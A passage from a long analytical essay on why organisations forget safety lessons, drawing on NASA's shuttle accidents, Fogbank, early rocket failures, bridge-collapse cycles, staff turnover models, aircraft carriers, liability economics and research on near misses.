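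NASA kept some lessons of Challenger, never properly adopted others, and may have forgotten the rest. It kept the new booster joint. It never properly adopted independent safety oversight. In 1990, before most of the cuts, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts. The lesson NASA most likely forgot concerns the transfer of control back to Johnson, because there the agency changed its practice and then reverted. The thinking behind the cuts of those years also suggests forgetting. In 1988 the head of NASA's shuttle flights, Richard Truly, had said that the agency would always have to treat the shuttle as a test vehicle. By 1995 an advisory committee was calling it "mature and reliable" and recommending less oversight, and NASA's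 leaders took its advice.

Foam and O-rings have nothing physically in common, so Columbia repeated Challenger only if we describe both accidents in general terms, as a known problem that managers had learned to live with. A shuttle had many known problems on every flight, as Vaughan points out in her chapter *System Effects*, and after an accident investigators look hardest at the one that caused it. NASA didn't accept all of these problems, and it stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in a fuel-line part. A fair test of the theory would count how many anomalies engineers accepted without any harm, and nobody seems to have done this for the shuttle. The board's agreement with Vaughan isn't independent support, since she largely wrote its chapter comparing the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume.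 Better support comes from a review team that NASA appointed in 1999 after several close calls. It reported before Columbia was lost, so without hindsight, that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

NASA's leaders may have remembered Challenger well but had other priorities. The shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, while money went to the space station. The drug firms whose attention to safety rose and fell after serious errors also had competing priorities. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* reports that they filed fewer patents while they were testing more.

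### Records that nobody reads

NASA also had a database of lessons, the Lessons Learned Information System, which went online in 1994. Its purpose, according to GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), was to save NASA from having to "relearn" the lessons of the past. NASA required managers to consult it throughout a project and add what they had learned.

After two Mars spacecraft failed in 1999, Congress asked GAO whether NASA's system for sharing lessons worked. GAO surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers, and only 23 per cent had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). GAO's *NASA* (2002) helps explain why. Managers had little time to write up lessons, and some feared that admitting mistakes would make them look like bad managers. Entries stayed in the database indefinitely,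 and nobody checked whether they were still relevant. By 2002 there were more than 900, and one manager complained of having to dig through irrelevant ones to find a few "jewels". Most people relied on programme reviews and conversations with colleagues instead. This works while the colleagues are there, but NASA officials told GAO that the agency was steadily losing expertise as people left.

Ten years later, an audit by NASA's inspector general covered 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had started between January 2005 and May 2011. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*, 57 per cent of the project managers had used the database and 43 per cent had contributed to it, which works out at 16 and 12 people. They described it as outdated, hard to use and short of relevant material. GCN (2012) reported that it cost $782,000 a year to run. The NASA Office of Inspector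 General judged it to be of "diminishing and questionable value" and partly blamed a poorly defined strategy. The share of contributors looks higher than in GAO's survey, but the two surveys covered different groups, so this may not be an improvement.

These figures show that people neglected the database, but not that NASA lost the lessons. NASA also passed on lessons through training and by revising its policies and guidelines, and an engineer who follows a revised design rule is using the lesson even if he has never opened the database. To show forgetting, an auditor would have to find a lesson that earlier projects had applied, a later project that did not apply it, and a database entry from which the later project's staff would have learned it. GAO concluded only that NASA had no assurance that its projects were applying past lessons.

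A story can preserve the reason for a rule along with the rule itself. The managers in GAO's survey asked for mentoring and "storytelling". According to Macleod, Kletz and other engineers started the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* to record stories of accidents, and its archive now holds almost 300 papers.

### Skill that was never written down

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the government decided to resume production to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret* takes this account from a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised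 the agency for keeping few records of the process.

Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. Workers on a production line learn by trial and error which adjustments produce a good batch. They teach one another in person and, since the line is running well, see little need to write everything down. If the line closes and they retire, a new team years later will have the official instructions but won't know which adjustments to make.

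Know-how of this sort is called tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on it, so if a whole generation stopped practising, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft. That August, the Los Angeles Times (1995) described a project at the weapons laboratories to record what scientists had until then handed down from person to person. Los Alamos scientists also feared that without such an archive, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons or resume production in ten or twenty years.

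Fogbank looks like the clearest case of forgetting so far, because it is easy to check that a production line once made usable material and later could not. But according to a set of questions and answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency's difficulties were normal for any new plant making a complex material, though retirements had made them worse. By the same account, the agency had since solved them, and the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. That version suited the agency. According to *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, others had an interest in exaggerating the loss, because lost know-how was an argument for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones.

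The same post sums up the technical problem as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If the original batches worked because of an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised, then the organisation had never learned some of the knowledge it was missing, and interviewing every retired worker might not have recovered it.

### Newcomers and old failures

The rocket company SpaceX launched its first rocket, the Falcon 1, three times before it reached orbit on the fourth attempt. The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, an opinion article, matches each failure to a much older one:

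| Falcon 1 launch | What went wrong | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| First | An aluminium tubing connection failed | Aluminium tubing melted on an early Atlas missile, and its makers switched to stainless steel |
| Second | Fuel sloshing in the tank sent the rocket out of control | The second Jupiter missile, 51 years earlier |
| Third | Leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second after separation | An Atlas overtook its own warhead in the 1960s, and a Thor hit its payload |

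According to the article, lessons were lost because the industry relied on veterans to speak up when a younger engineer proposed something that had already failed. Hardly anyone wrote these failures down or taught them. A new company had few veterans, so its engineers had to discover the problems for themselves.

SpaceX had never learned these lessons, so at most the industry had forgotten them, and even that is uncertain. The tubing failures are a poor match, because heat melted the Atlas tubing and the Falcon's failed for a different reason. Engineers can also search fifty years of rocket failures and find a precedent for almost any new one. The important question is what SpaceX's engineers knew before each launch. If they had considered sloshing and accepted the risk, then the second failure happened because people who knew the history misjudged the risk. According to the article, they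 also avoided an old mistake. A Delta 3 rocket had crashed after running out of hydraulic fluid, but the Falcon 1 used its own fuel for the hydraulics, so it had no separate supply to run out of.

The same article contains a better example from established companies. In 1986 a chafed wire shut down the engine of a Delta rocket. The industry changed its practices in response, adding inspections, tests, new procedures and special tools. Twelve years later a chafed wire destroyed a Titan 4. Evidence is missing on whether the Titan's crews had stopped using the new procedures, or had followed them and been unlucky.

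### Do bridges collapse every thirty years?

Some engineers think a whole profession can forget on a regular schedule. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed to a series of famous bridge collapses, which Discover lists as the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. The engineer Henry Petroski popularised the idea. In his version, designers are careful with a new type of bridge. As it succeeds, they build it longer and more slender, and a new generation forgets why the first designers were cautious. Eventually a force that didn't matter in the smaller bridges brings down a large one, and the profession moves on to another type.

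Chance alone would rarely produce such even gaps. If we fix the first and last dates and place the other three collapses at random in the 123 years between them, the probability that all four gaps are at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400.

But Sibly and Walker did not choose these five bridges at random. They examined 143 accidents, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, and the pattern rests on a handful of them. Suppose that only thirty had been prominent enough to qualify, spread at random over the same 123 years. A researcher starting from the Dee would have a better than three-quarters chance of finding a collapse 28 to 33 years later, and roughly a one in three chance of doing so four times in a row. Being free to start from another bridge or choose a different interval would raise the odds further. Sibly and Walker did have a reason for their choice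 that was unrelated to dates. Sibly's thesis, as Petroski described it in American Scientist, dealt with failures caused by stretching an existing design to fit new situations, and covered four types of large metal bridge. But deciding which collapses fit that description takes judgement, and five dates are a very small sample.

Petroski also made a prediction, which is a better test. According to the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska, he expected a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, to fail catastrophically around 2000. That year, London's new Millennium Bridge swayed under pedestrians and had to close until engineers fitted dampers. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski presented it as the next case, although it was a footbridge and did not collapse. After a road bridge in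 Minneapolis fell, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". If a failure seven years late counts as a correct prediction, one seven years early presumably does too, and that fifteen-year window covers half of every thirty-year cycle.

The account of how designers become overconfident may be right even if the thirty-year pattern is only a result of which failures were selected. But overconfidence doesn't always involve forgetting. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and Petroski himself says that engineers had not previously observed the effect this had on the Millennium Bridge. Its designers failed to question an assumption, but they had no earlier lesson to forget.

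## Does high staff turnover erase an organisation's memory?

If Kletz was right that only people have memory, we should be able to estimate how fast an organisation forgets from how fast its staff change. Suppose N people work at a company when an accident happens there. Over the next year a fraction a of them leave, so N(1 − a) witnesses remain. Meanwhile the company fills the vacancies and adds new posts, and its headcount grows by a fraction g, to N(1 + g). Witnesses now make up (1 − a)/(1 + g) of the staff. If attrition and growth stay the same, their share after t years is

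((1 − a)/(1 + g))ᵗ

Madsen thought turnover might explain why coal mines became dangerous again within about five years of a death. According to BYU, he pointed out that 37 per cent of mining employees leave each year. At that rate, if the workforce stayed the same size, 10 per cent of a mine's staff after five years would have worked there when the death happened. In a company that loses 15 per cent of its staff a year but doubles its headcount annually, the share who were there for an event falls to 18 per cent in two years.

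| Attrition and growth each year | Witnesses after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% leave, no growth | 63% | 40% | 10% |
| 15% leave, no growth | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| Nobody leaves, headcount doubles | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 15% leave, headcount doubles | 43% | 18% | 1% |

In the fast-growing company, hiring lowers the share of staff who remember a disaster much more than departures do. In general, growth of g lowers this share as much as attrition of g/(1 + g), so doubling the headcount every year has the same effect as replacing half the staff every year.

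The two are not quite equivalent, though. If the growing company had 1,000 staff at the time of the accident, about 720 witnesses still work there two years later, among 4,000 people. An engineer who knows she needs advice can find one of them. The share of witnesses matters more when nobody realises there is anything to ask, because then a witness has to be present by chance. If 18 per cent of staff are witnesses, a random team of five includes at least one 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.82⁵).

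The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which is rarely true. *Knowledge management and transfer for mine emergency response* (Vaught, Mallett and colleagues, 2006) describes American coal miners as a cohort who had joined twenty or more years earlier and managed to stay, with few younger people coming in. That is hard to reconcile with turnover of 37 per cent unless some jobs or mines lost people much faster than others. If half the jobs at a mine turn over at 70 per cent a year and the other half at 4 per cent, average attrition is still 37 per cent, but 41 per cent of the original workforce remains after five years instead of 10 per cent. The formula can also overestimate how many witnesses to an accident remain, because managers may dismiss the people they blame and survivors may leave because they can't face going back underground.

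The match between the 10 per cent figure and Madsen's five-year fade is suggestive at best. By the formula, six in ten witnesses have gone after two years, yet the protection Madsen measured was only starting to weaken by then. A mine may need only a minority of witnesses to stay careful, but nobody knows how large a minority, and almost any fade would fit if we could choose any threshold. Turnover of this size is also ordinary. Kuhn and Yu's *How Costly is Turnover?* (2019) quotes official statistics showing that departures from American employers came to 43 per cent of employment in 2017. At that rate 6 per cent of staff would remain after five years, so if losing witnesses were enough to erase a lesson, most American employers would forget their lessons about as fast as the mines did.

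Madsen offered turnover as his opinion of why the protection faded. He also suggested that a death works as a wake-up call, and that alertness can wear off even in people who never change jobs. A proper test would compare how fast the protection faded at mines with high and low turnover.

### What departures and newcomers cost

A production line for salted codfish provides an unusually clear example of dilution. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, recorded who was cutting fish on each of 225 shifts and how long each person had done the job. The work needed little technical knowledge, but beginners were slow because they were afraid of the fast mechanical saw. At first, about three permanent employees ran the line, and they produced more than 1.2 hours' worth of standard output per hour worked. When demand rose, the company brought in temporary workers with no experience. The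 crew grew to between six and ten people, and output per hour worked fell by about a third, to roughly 0.8 of the standard. The equipment and layout stayed the same, and the supervisors hardly changed.

After nearly all the temporary workers had left, a crew of five or six beat the standard again. López and Suñé call the slump forgetting, but they define forgetting as any fall in the crew's average experience, so hiring a beginner counts. The permanent workers knew as much as before, so dilution made the line perform worse for a while but erased nothing. If the task were dangerous, though, an accident could happen during the slump.

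Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analysed 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. Higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but the effect depended on "process conformance", or how strictly a store's managers held staff to standard procedures. Turnover markedly hurt performance in stores where managers tolerated deviations from the procedures, but not in stores where managers enforced them.

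One plausible reason is that the strict stores keep more of their knowledge in procedures, which newcomers can learn quickly. Another possibility is that managers who enforce procedures are simply better managers. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks, such as restocking a shelf. Deciding whether to evacuate a mine is not that kind of work, so strict procedures may protect a company's everyday operations from turnover and do much less for its emergency response.

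However, a later study of 30 divisions of one agency, *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), found that for tasks with high process conformance, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. Strict procedures might therefore allow an organisation to tolerate moderate but not unlimited turnover.

Most of this research is hard to interpret because people also quit when a workplace is doing badly. *Unit-Level Voluntary Turnover Rates and Customer Service Quality*, for example, found from 59,602 customer surveys that customers rated service lower in work units that more people had left. But poor service can make a job unpleasant, so it may have caused some of the departures. Kuhn and Yu point out that yearly data make it very hard to tell which came first. Monthly data, such as Ton and Huckman's, reduce the problem.

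Kuhn and Yu studied daily sales at 118 menswear stores, most of them in the Chinese province of Guangdong, each with a team of two to seven people. The company dismissed sales staff only when it closed a store, and anyone who quit had to give two weeks' notice. Poor sales after a saleswoman gave notice therefore could not have caused her to leave. Each departure cost the company the equivalent of about 63 days of one employee's wages.

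Little of that cost looks like lost memory. Almost two-thirds of the lost output came before the worker left. Kuhn and Yu attribute the losses to the time colleagues spent on recruitment, lower morale in the last days before a departure, gaps in staffing and the effort of settling in a replacement. Sales dipped for only about two days after a departure. A menswear shop probably has less knowledge to lose than a chemical plant. Still, the study shows that turnover can be expensive without making an organisation forget anything, so a drop in performance after people leave is weak evidence that they took vital knowledge with them.

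### Where turnover made no visible difference

A 1990 study of the Liberty shipyards found that hiring and firing made no significant contribution to changes in productivity, according to López and Suñé. If that is right, the yards were losing knowledge for some other reason, or not losing it at all. Thompson used better records to examine the link between forgetting and labour turnover, and found so little forgetting that there may have been hardly any for turnover to explain.

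A 1995 study of 36 pizza shops, which López and Suñé also describe, looked for a link between turnover and falling productivity and could not confirm one, though its researchers still suspected turnover as a cause of lost knowledge. Results like this don't rule out an effect, which may be too small or too brief to show up in the data. López and Suñé suspect that earlier studies left too much time between observations. On the codfish line they studied, the whole episode was over within a year, and a researcher with a few widely spaced readings could easily have missed it.

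### Aircraft carriers

American aircraft carriers are hard to reconcile with the idea that turnover erases memory. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two of them, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific. Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half of the officers left each year.

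The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave at any time fails badly for sailors, who serve tours of limited length. In a simplified model where every tour lasts forty months and starting dates are evenly staggered, the share of the crew who witnessed an event falls in a straight line, to half after twenty months and zero after forty. Only 30 per cent of this crew leaves each year, compared with 37 per cent in mining. Yet a mine that loses people at random at that rate still has 21 per cent of its witnesses after forty months, when the ship has none.

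Carriers nevertheless handled dangerous work very reliably. When an aircraft lands, its tailhook catches a cable, and four engines below deck absorb the pull. Crews set these engines by hand for the weight of each aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can tear out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error. Experienced crew members guessed that six or seven errors that serious had occurred in the whole American fleet over twenty years. Nobody recorded wrong settings caught in time, so the number of near misses is unknown.

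Rochlin and colleagues attribute this partly to the experience people bring from other ships. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted sailors, often spend many years in one speciality and move between similar ships, and many officers have served on other carriers. Very few people stay on one ship for long, so most of the memory is held across the fleet and reaches each ship through the people who join it. Because tours are staggered, newcomers also always find someone aboard who knows that particular ship, except around a major refit.

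Those people have to pass on what they know, and the Navy makes this part of everyone's job. A typical lieutenant commander is trying to master his present post, train his juniors and learn about his next assignment at once. When he arrives, he usually has no more than a few weeks to absorb what his predecessors knew about the ship, its people and his task.

Written procedures help less than one might expect in a military organisation. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's flight manuals as a book of historical errors. The manuals list actions that have ended badly but contain little on how to run a flight deck well, and no document explains how to make the whole ship work together. One senior chief said of the written rules, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

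The rest comes from practice. On a day of heavy flying the crew makes between 600 and 1,000 engine settings, with up to a dozen people listening for mistakes. A new sailor can see several thousand settings in a week, and if he gets one wrong, someone will probably tell him within seconds. Miners get no such practice in recognising an underground heating, so the carrier is only limited evidence about rare disasters.

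Performance suffers quickly when the practice stops. After an ordinary refit, a crew spends many weeks relearning how to handle single aircraft, and many more working up to a full deck. On one ship the Navy cut this period by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The Navy also often loses individual improvements before they become standard, and an officer who becomes very good at a task may never do it at sea again.

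Rochlin and colleagues even credit the turnover with part of the carriers' success. Young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs defend the established way, and the argument keeps people from growing complacent. Sailors also carry lessons from ship to ship as "sea stories". This may be right, but the researchers had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison, and they chose to study carriers because carriers performed so well. The same project also studied air traffic control and an electricity grid, which were highly reliable too but relied on stable teams and long experience. So constant rotation is compatible with reliability but not necessary for it.

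The finding also covers only part of what a carrier does. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research studied units such as flight operations, which leaves out navigation, weapons handling and much else. In the same period, the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might have been partly due to a difficult exercise that combined parts of two usually separate ones.

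Constant drilling preserves actions better than the reasons for them. *Organizing for Reliability* repeats an old story about an inspecting officer who asked what one part of a gun drill was for. Nobody could tell him until a veteran of the First World War watched the drill and recognised that the step had been for holding the horses. Dropping that step would have done no harm, but a crew that can't explain a useless step may not be able to explain an essential one either.

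### When a lesson leaves with the staff

American coal mining was losing its knowledge of mine rescue because people left and hardly anyone replaced them. The industry employed about 221,000 people in 1977 and only about 75,000 by the time Vaught and colleagues wrote. Job cuts and mine closures reduced the number of trained rescuers. Those who kept their jobs were aging, and few newcomers arrived to learn from them. The law required every underground mine to have rescue teams available. In 1992, a committee in Pennsylvania found that the state met this requirement with almost no teams to spare, and that nobody knew for sure what rescue equipment was available or where it was.

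Serious emergencies had also become less common, so younger miners had fewer chances to see a rescue. Much of the rescue experience had already been lost along with the jobs, and most of the people who still had it were likely to retire at about the same time. One veteran expected that within 10 to 15 years only a handful of people would have any experience of a rescue. In response, the researchers interviewed thirty veterans for 60 to 90 minutes each and recorded their accounts of particular moments in past emergencies, including the decisions they had faced.

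Turnover is most likely to erase knowledge that only a few people have. If each person has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, each has a 56 per cent chance of having left after five years. If two people know how to do a job, the chance that both have left by then is 31 per cent. If ten people know, it is about 0.3 per cent. These figures hold only if people leave independently. If all ten work in one team and the company closes it, or they all follow their manager to a competitor, ten experts offer no more protection than one. The Navy's staggered tours reduce the risk of everyone leaving at once.

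Practice and written records can both make up for departures. When people use a skill every day, newcomers learn it before the veterans leave, even if nobody has written much down, as on the flight deck. But a written record may be all that successors have of a skill used once in twenty years, and the makers of Fogbank left few records.

An attrition rate alone is a poor guide to whether an organisation will forget. To judge that, a manager has to ask, for each critical task, how many people could do it tomorrow, whether they are likely to leave together, when they last did it, and how much a newcomer could learn from the documentation. Emergency plans are likely to do badly on these questions, because often only two or three people wrote the plan and nobody has ever had to use it.

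## Why do organisations underinvest in preparing for rare failures?

A company can remember a disaster well and still decline to pay for preventing the next one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. On average it prevents $50 million of harm a year, five times its cost. But if the company has only $500 million to lose, the disaster would bankrupt it and leave other people to bear the remaining $4.5 billion. The owners would turn the precaution down because it costs $10 million a year and saves them an average of only $5 million, which is 1 per cent of $500 million.

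Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how such people and firms behave. A person with $30,000, he points out, treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. Shavell calls a level of care efficient if it minimises

x + p(x)L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident with that much care, and L is the loss if the accident happens. A company that looks only at average costs, and whose assets y are smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. In the example the two calculations give opposite answers:

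| $ million a year | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, without the precaution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Society, with it | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Company, without the precaution | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Company, with it | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The company would pay for the precaution only if it had more than $1 billion to lose.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If a court would accept this precaution as sufficient care, taking it would remove the company's 2 per cent chance of losing everything, rather than halving it as under strict liability. The company would then pay for the precaution if it had more than $500 million to lose. The company in the example has exactly that much, so it would be indifferent. Shavell proves more generally that firms start to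 take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But the negligence rule works only if a court can tell which precautions a careful firm would have taken against a disaster that hardly anyone has seen.

Insurance doesn't always solve this problem. Full cover would cost the company at least $50 million a year even with the precaution, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm that the company would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that a firm in this position, if it looks only at average outcomes, won't buy any cover unless the law requires it to. If the law does, the result depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. An insurer that can check will charge $50 million less to a company that has taken the precaution, so the company will spend $10 million to get the discount. If the insurer can't check, the company has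 no financial reason to take the precaution and will skip it to save the $10 million.

Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million that must take out a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant, and might then cut back on safety inspections and staff training. An insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place, but judging how well the operators are trained is much harder. Preparedness consists largely of training and practice, so compulsory insurance is likely to weaken it.

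A regulator could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets before doing something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people willing to pay the $100,000.

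In theory, firms that cannot pay for their accidents can also take too much care, though *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that this happens only under certain conditions. One reason is that a bankrupt company loses everything anyway, including whatever it saved by skimping on precautions, so precautions effectively cost it less than it spends on them. In the example, this discount is tiny. With the precaution in place, the company goes bankrupt in 1 per cent of years, so the $10 million effectively costs it $9.9 million. The effect could matter for a firm that is quite likely to have an accident, but hardly for one that faces a rare disaster.

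The person who makes the decision often has even less at stake than the company. A manager who stays for three years has a 5.9 per cent chance of seeing the disaster without the precaution (1 − 0.98³) and a 3.0 per cent chance with it. If he declines the precaution, he saves $30 million, which his superiors will notice, and he will very probably leave before anything happens. If the disaster does happen, he can lose his job and his reputation, but he could never pay for a significant part of the damage. Economists have a standard theorem that it makes no difference how a regulator divides penalties among the people responsible for an accident, but Pommey (2026) shows that the theorem fails when the person a firm hires to prevent accidents could not pay the penalty.

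The argument so far assumes people who care only about money. Most managers would also hate to be responsible for a death, and Shavell mentions prison as a deterrent for those who wouldn't care enough about that. But these motives depend on managers believing that the disaster could happen, and their own experience will seldom persuade them.

### What a clean record can rule out

The company's managers may reply that nothing has gone wrong in thirty years. If the chance of a disaster is p in every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the highest plausible value of p to be the one at which a record this clean would still occur 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

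| Years without a disaster | 3/n | Exact upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

A company can learn very little about its yearly risk of disaster from three years without one. Even thirty such years are compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 10 per cent, as well as with no risk at all. The company would need 149 years without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly risk was below 2 per cent, and 299 to show that it was below 1 per cent. By then it would have replaced its equipment and staff several times, so the early years would be weak evidence about its current risk. A hundred similar plants can accumulate 300 years of experience in three, but only if they really are similar and no shared weakness threatens all of them at once.

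For a plant that has run for three years, 63 per cent is an upper bound on the yearly chance of an explosion, not an estimate of it. The plant's engineers could probably rule out a figure that high without any record at all. The record adds very little to what people already believed. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 2 per cent. Thirty clean years, about the length of a career, should raise his probability for the lower figure only from 50 to about 58 per cent.

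### Learning the odds by experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how people choose when they have only their own observations to go on. They offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three gambles each, from a set of six, for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of the odds. The others saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn from that button's odds. They could click as often as they liked before deciding which button to draw from for money.

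One of the six problems resembles the choice of whether to take a precaution. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of the students who read the odds, but only 28 per cent of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the share of students who chose the option with the better average differed between the groups by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the difference was consistent with rare outcomes having less influence on the students who clicked, although one of the six differences could have been due to chance.

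The students clicked a median of only 15 times across both buttons, and 78 per cent of the time they met the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In a small sample, a rare outcome is often more likely to be under-represented than over-represented. Someone who draws 20 times from a button with a 10 per cent outcome will see it twice on average, but 39 people in 100 will see it once or never, and only 32 will see it more than twice. In the gamble with the large loss, all 12 students who met that loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with six of the 13 who met it at least as often as expected.

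Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that these small samples explain the whole effect. On that view, the students reasoned well but happened to see unrepresentative outcomes. One result of the original experiment counts against this. What a student saw in the second half of the clicks predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent. Students who weighed all the evidence equally would not have favoured the later half, and recent outcomes are unlikely to include a rare one.

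The disagreement affects how much a longer record would help. If small samples are the only problem, managers need a longer record, such as the accident statistics of their whole industry. But if managers also give too little weight to the older part of a record, a longer one will help less.

The participants were students playing for cents, and the rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5 per cent per draw. The manager in the example sees three draws, at 2 per cent each, before he moves on. He can also read a risk assessment, so his choice is partly a decision from description, and people tend to give rare events too much weight in such decisions. The experiment therefore predicts neglect mainly in organisations where people trust their own experience at work over written risk assessments.

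### Near misses that reassure

Near misses could make up for some of this missing experience if managers took them as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded. Only the manager whose mission failed got a clearly different rating, although luck separated him from the manager with the near miss.

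In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to plan daily operations using estimates of possible wheel damage. In one version, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more readily. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, repeating the correct probability to managers won't do much, because they may already accept it.

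People are sometimes right to take some comfort from an escape. If a certain kind of storm had passed a hundred times without damage, that would be decent evidence that it was harmless. But a single escape is very weak evidence of safety, because an event with a one in ten chance of turning into a disaster will still end well nine times out of ten. The event also shows that the hazard is real.

The effect also appears with hurricanes. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that information about earlier near misses can lead people to underestimate the danger. Newswise describes an experiment in which people who had come through a near miss chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. Participants who were experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake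 as the general public.

A near miss can alarm people as well as reassure them. The same researchers, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, later studied when each happens in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). The reaction seems to depend on how people describe the event to themselves. According to PreventionWeb, people who see it as a disaster they avoided conclude that they or their defences are resilient and do less about the next hazard, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened notice how vulnerable they were. An incident report can therefore influence what a company does next by stating what the damage would have been if the wind had changed or the operator had been away.

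Evidence from real organisations is somewhat more encouraging. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines do learn from close calls, with room for improvement, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Airlines have many flights to learn from, and aviation has an official definition of a near miss, so staff do not have to decide for themselves what counts as one. Elsewhere, near misses can go unreported. Madsen also studied two decades of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety, which is presumably when the agency most needs the warnings.

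### Prevention earns little credit

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a title taken from an interviewee's remark, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why most attempts to use methods such as lean production produce no significant results, although the same methods have transformed a few companies. Part of the answer, according to *Superstitious Learning* in The Systems Thinker, is that a defect is easy to see and quick to repair, while improving the process that causes defects takes time and may not work. Companies also reward people who fix problems more than people who prevent them.

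Repenning and Sterman describe how this becomes a trap. Suppose a team spends 10 of its 40 hours a week on maintenance. Its manager needs more output, so he moves those 10 hours to production. Output rises by a third at once, and he looks like a good manager. But the neglected machines lose, say, 5 per cent of their productivity each month. After about six months the team produces less in 40 hours than it used to in 30, and its manager has even less time to spare for maintenance. If he restores the 10 hours, output will fall by another quarter before it recovers, so he is tempted to demand longer hours instead.

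This manager finds out within a year that something is wrong. A manager who cancels emergency drills also gains extra hours, but output never falls as a result, because the drills had no effect on normal production. The emergency they prepared people for may not come for decades. Until it does, the company doesn't see the decline in results that is the only thing that might get it out of the trap. Repenning and Sterman studied process improvement, not disasters, so this extension of their argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

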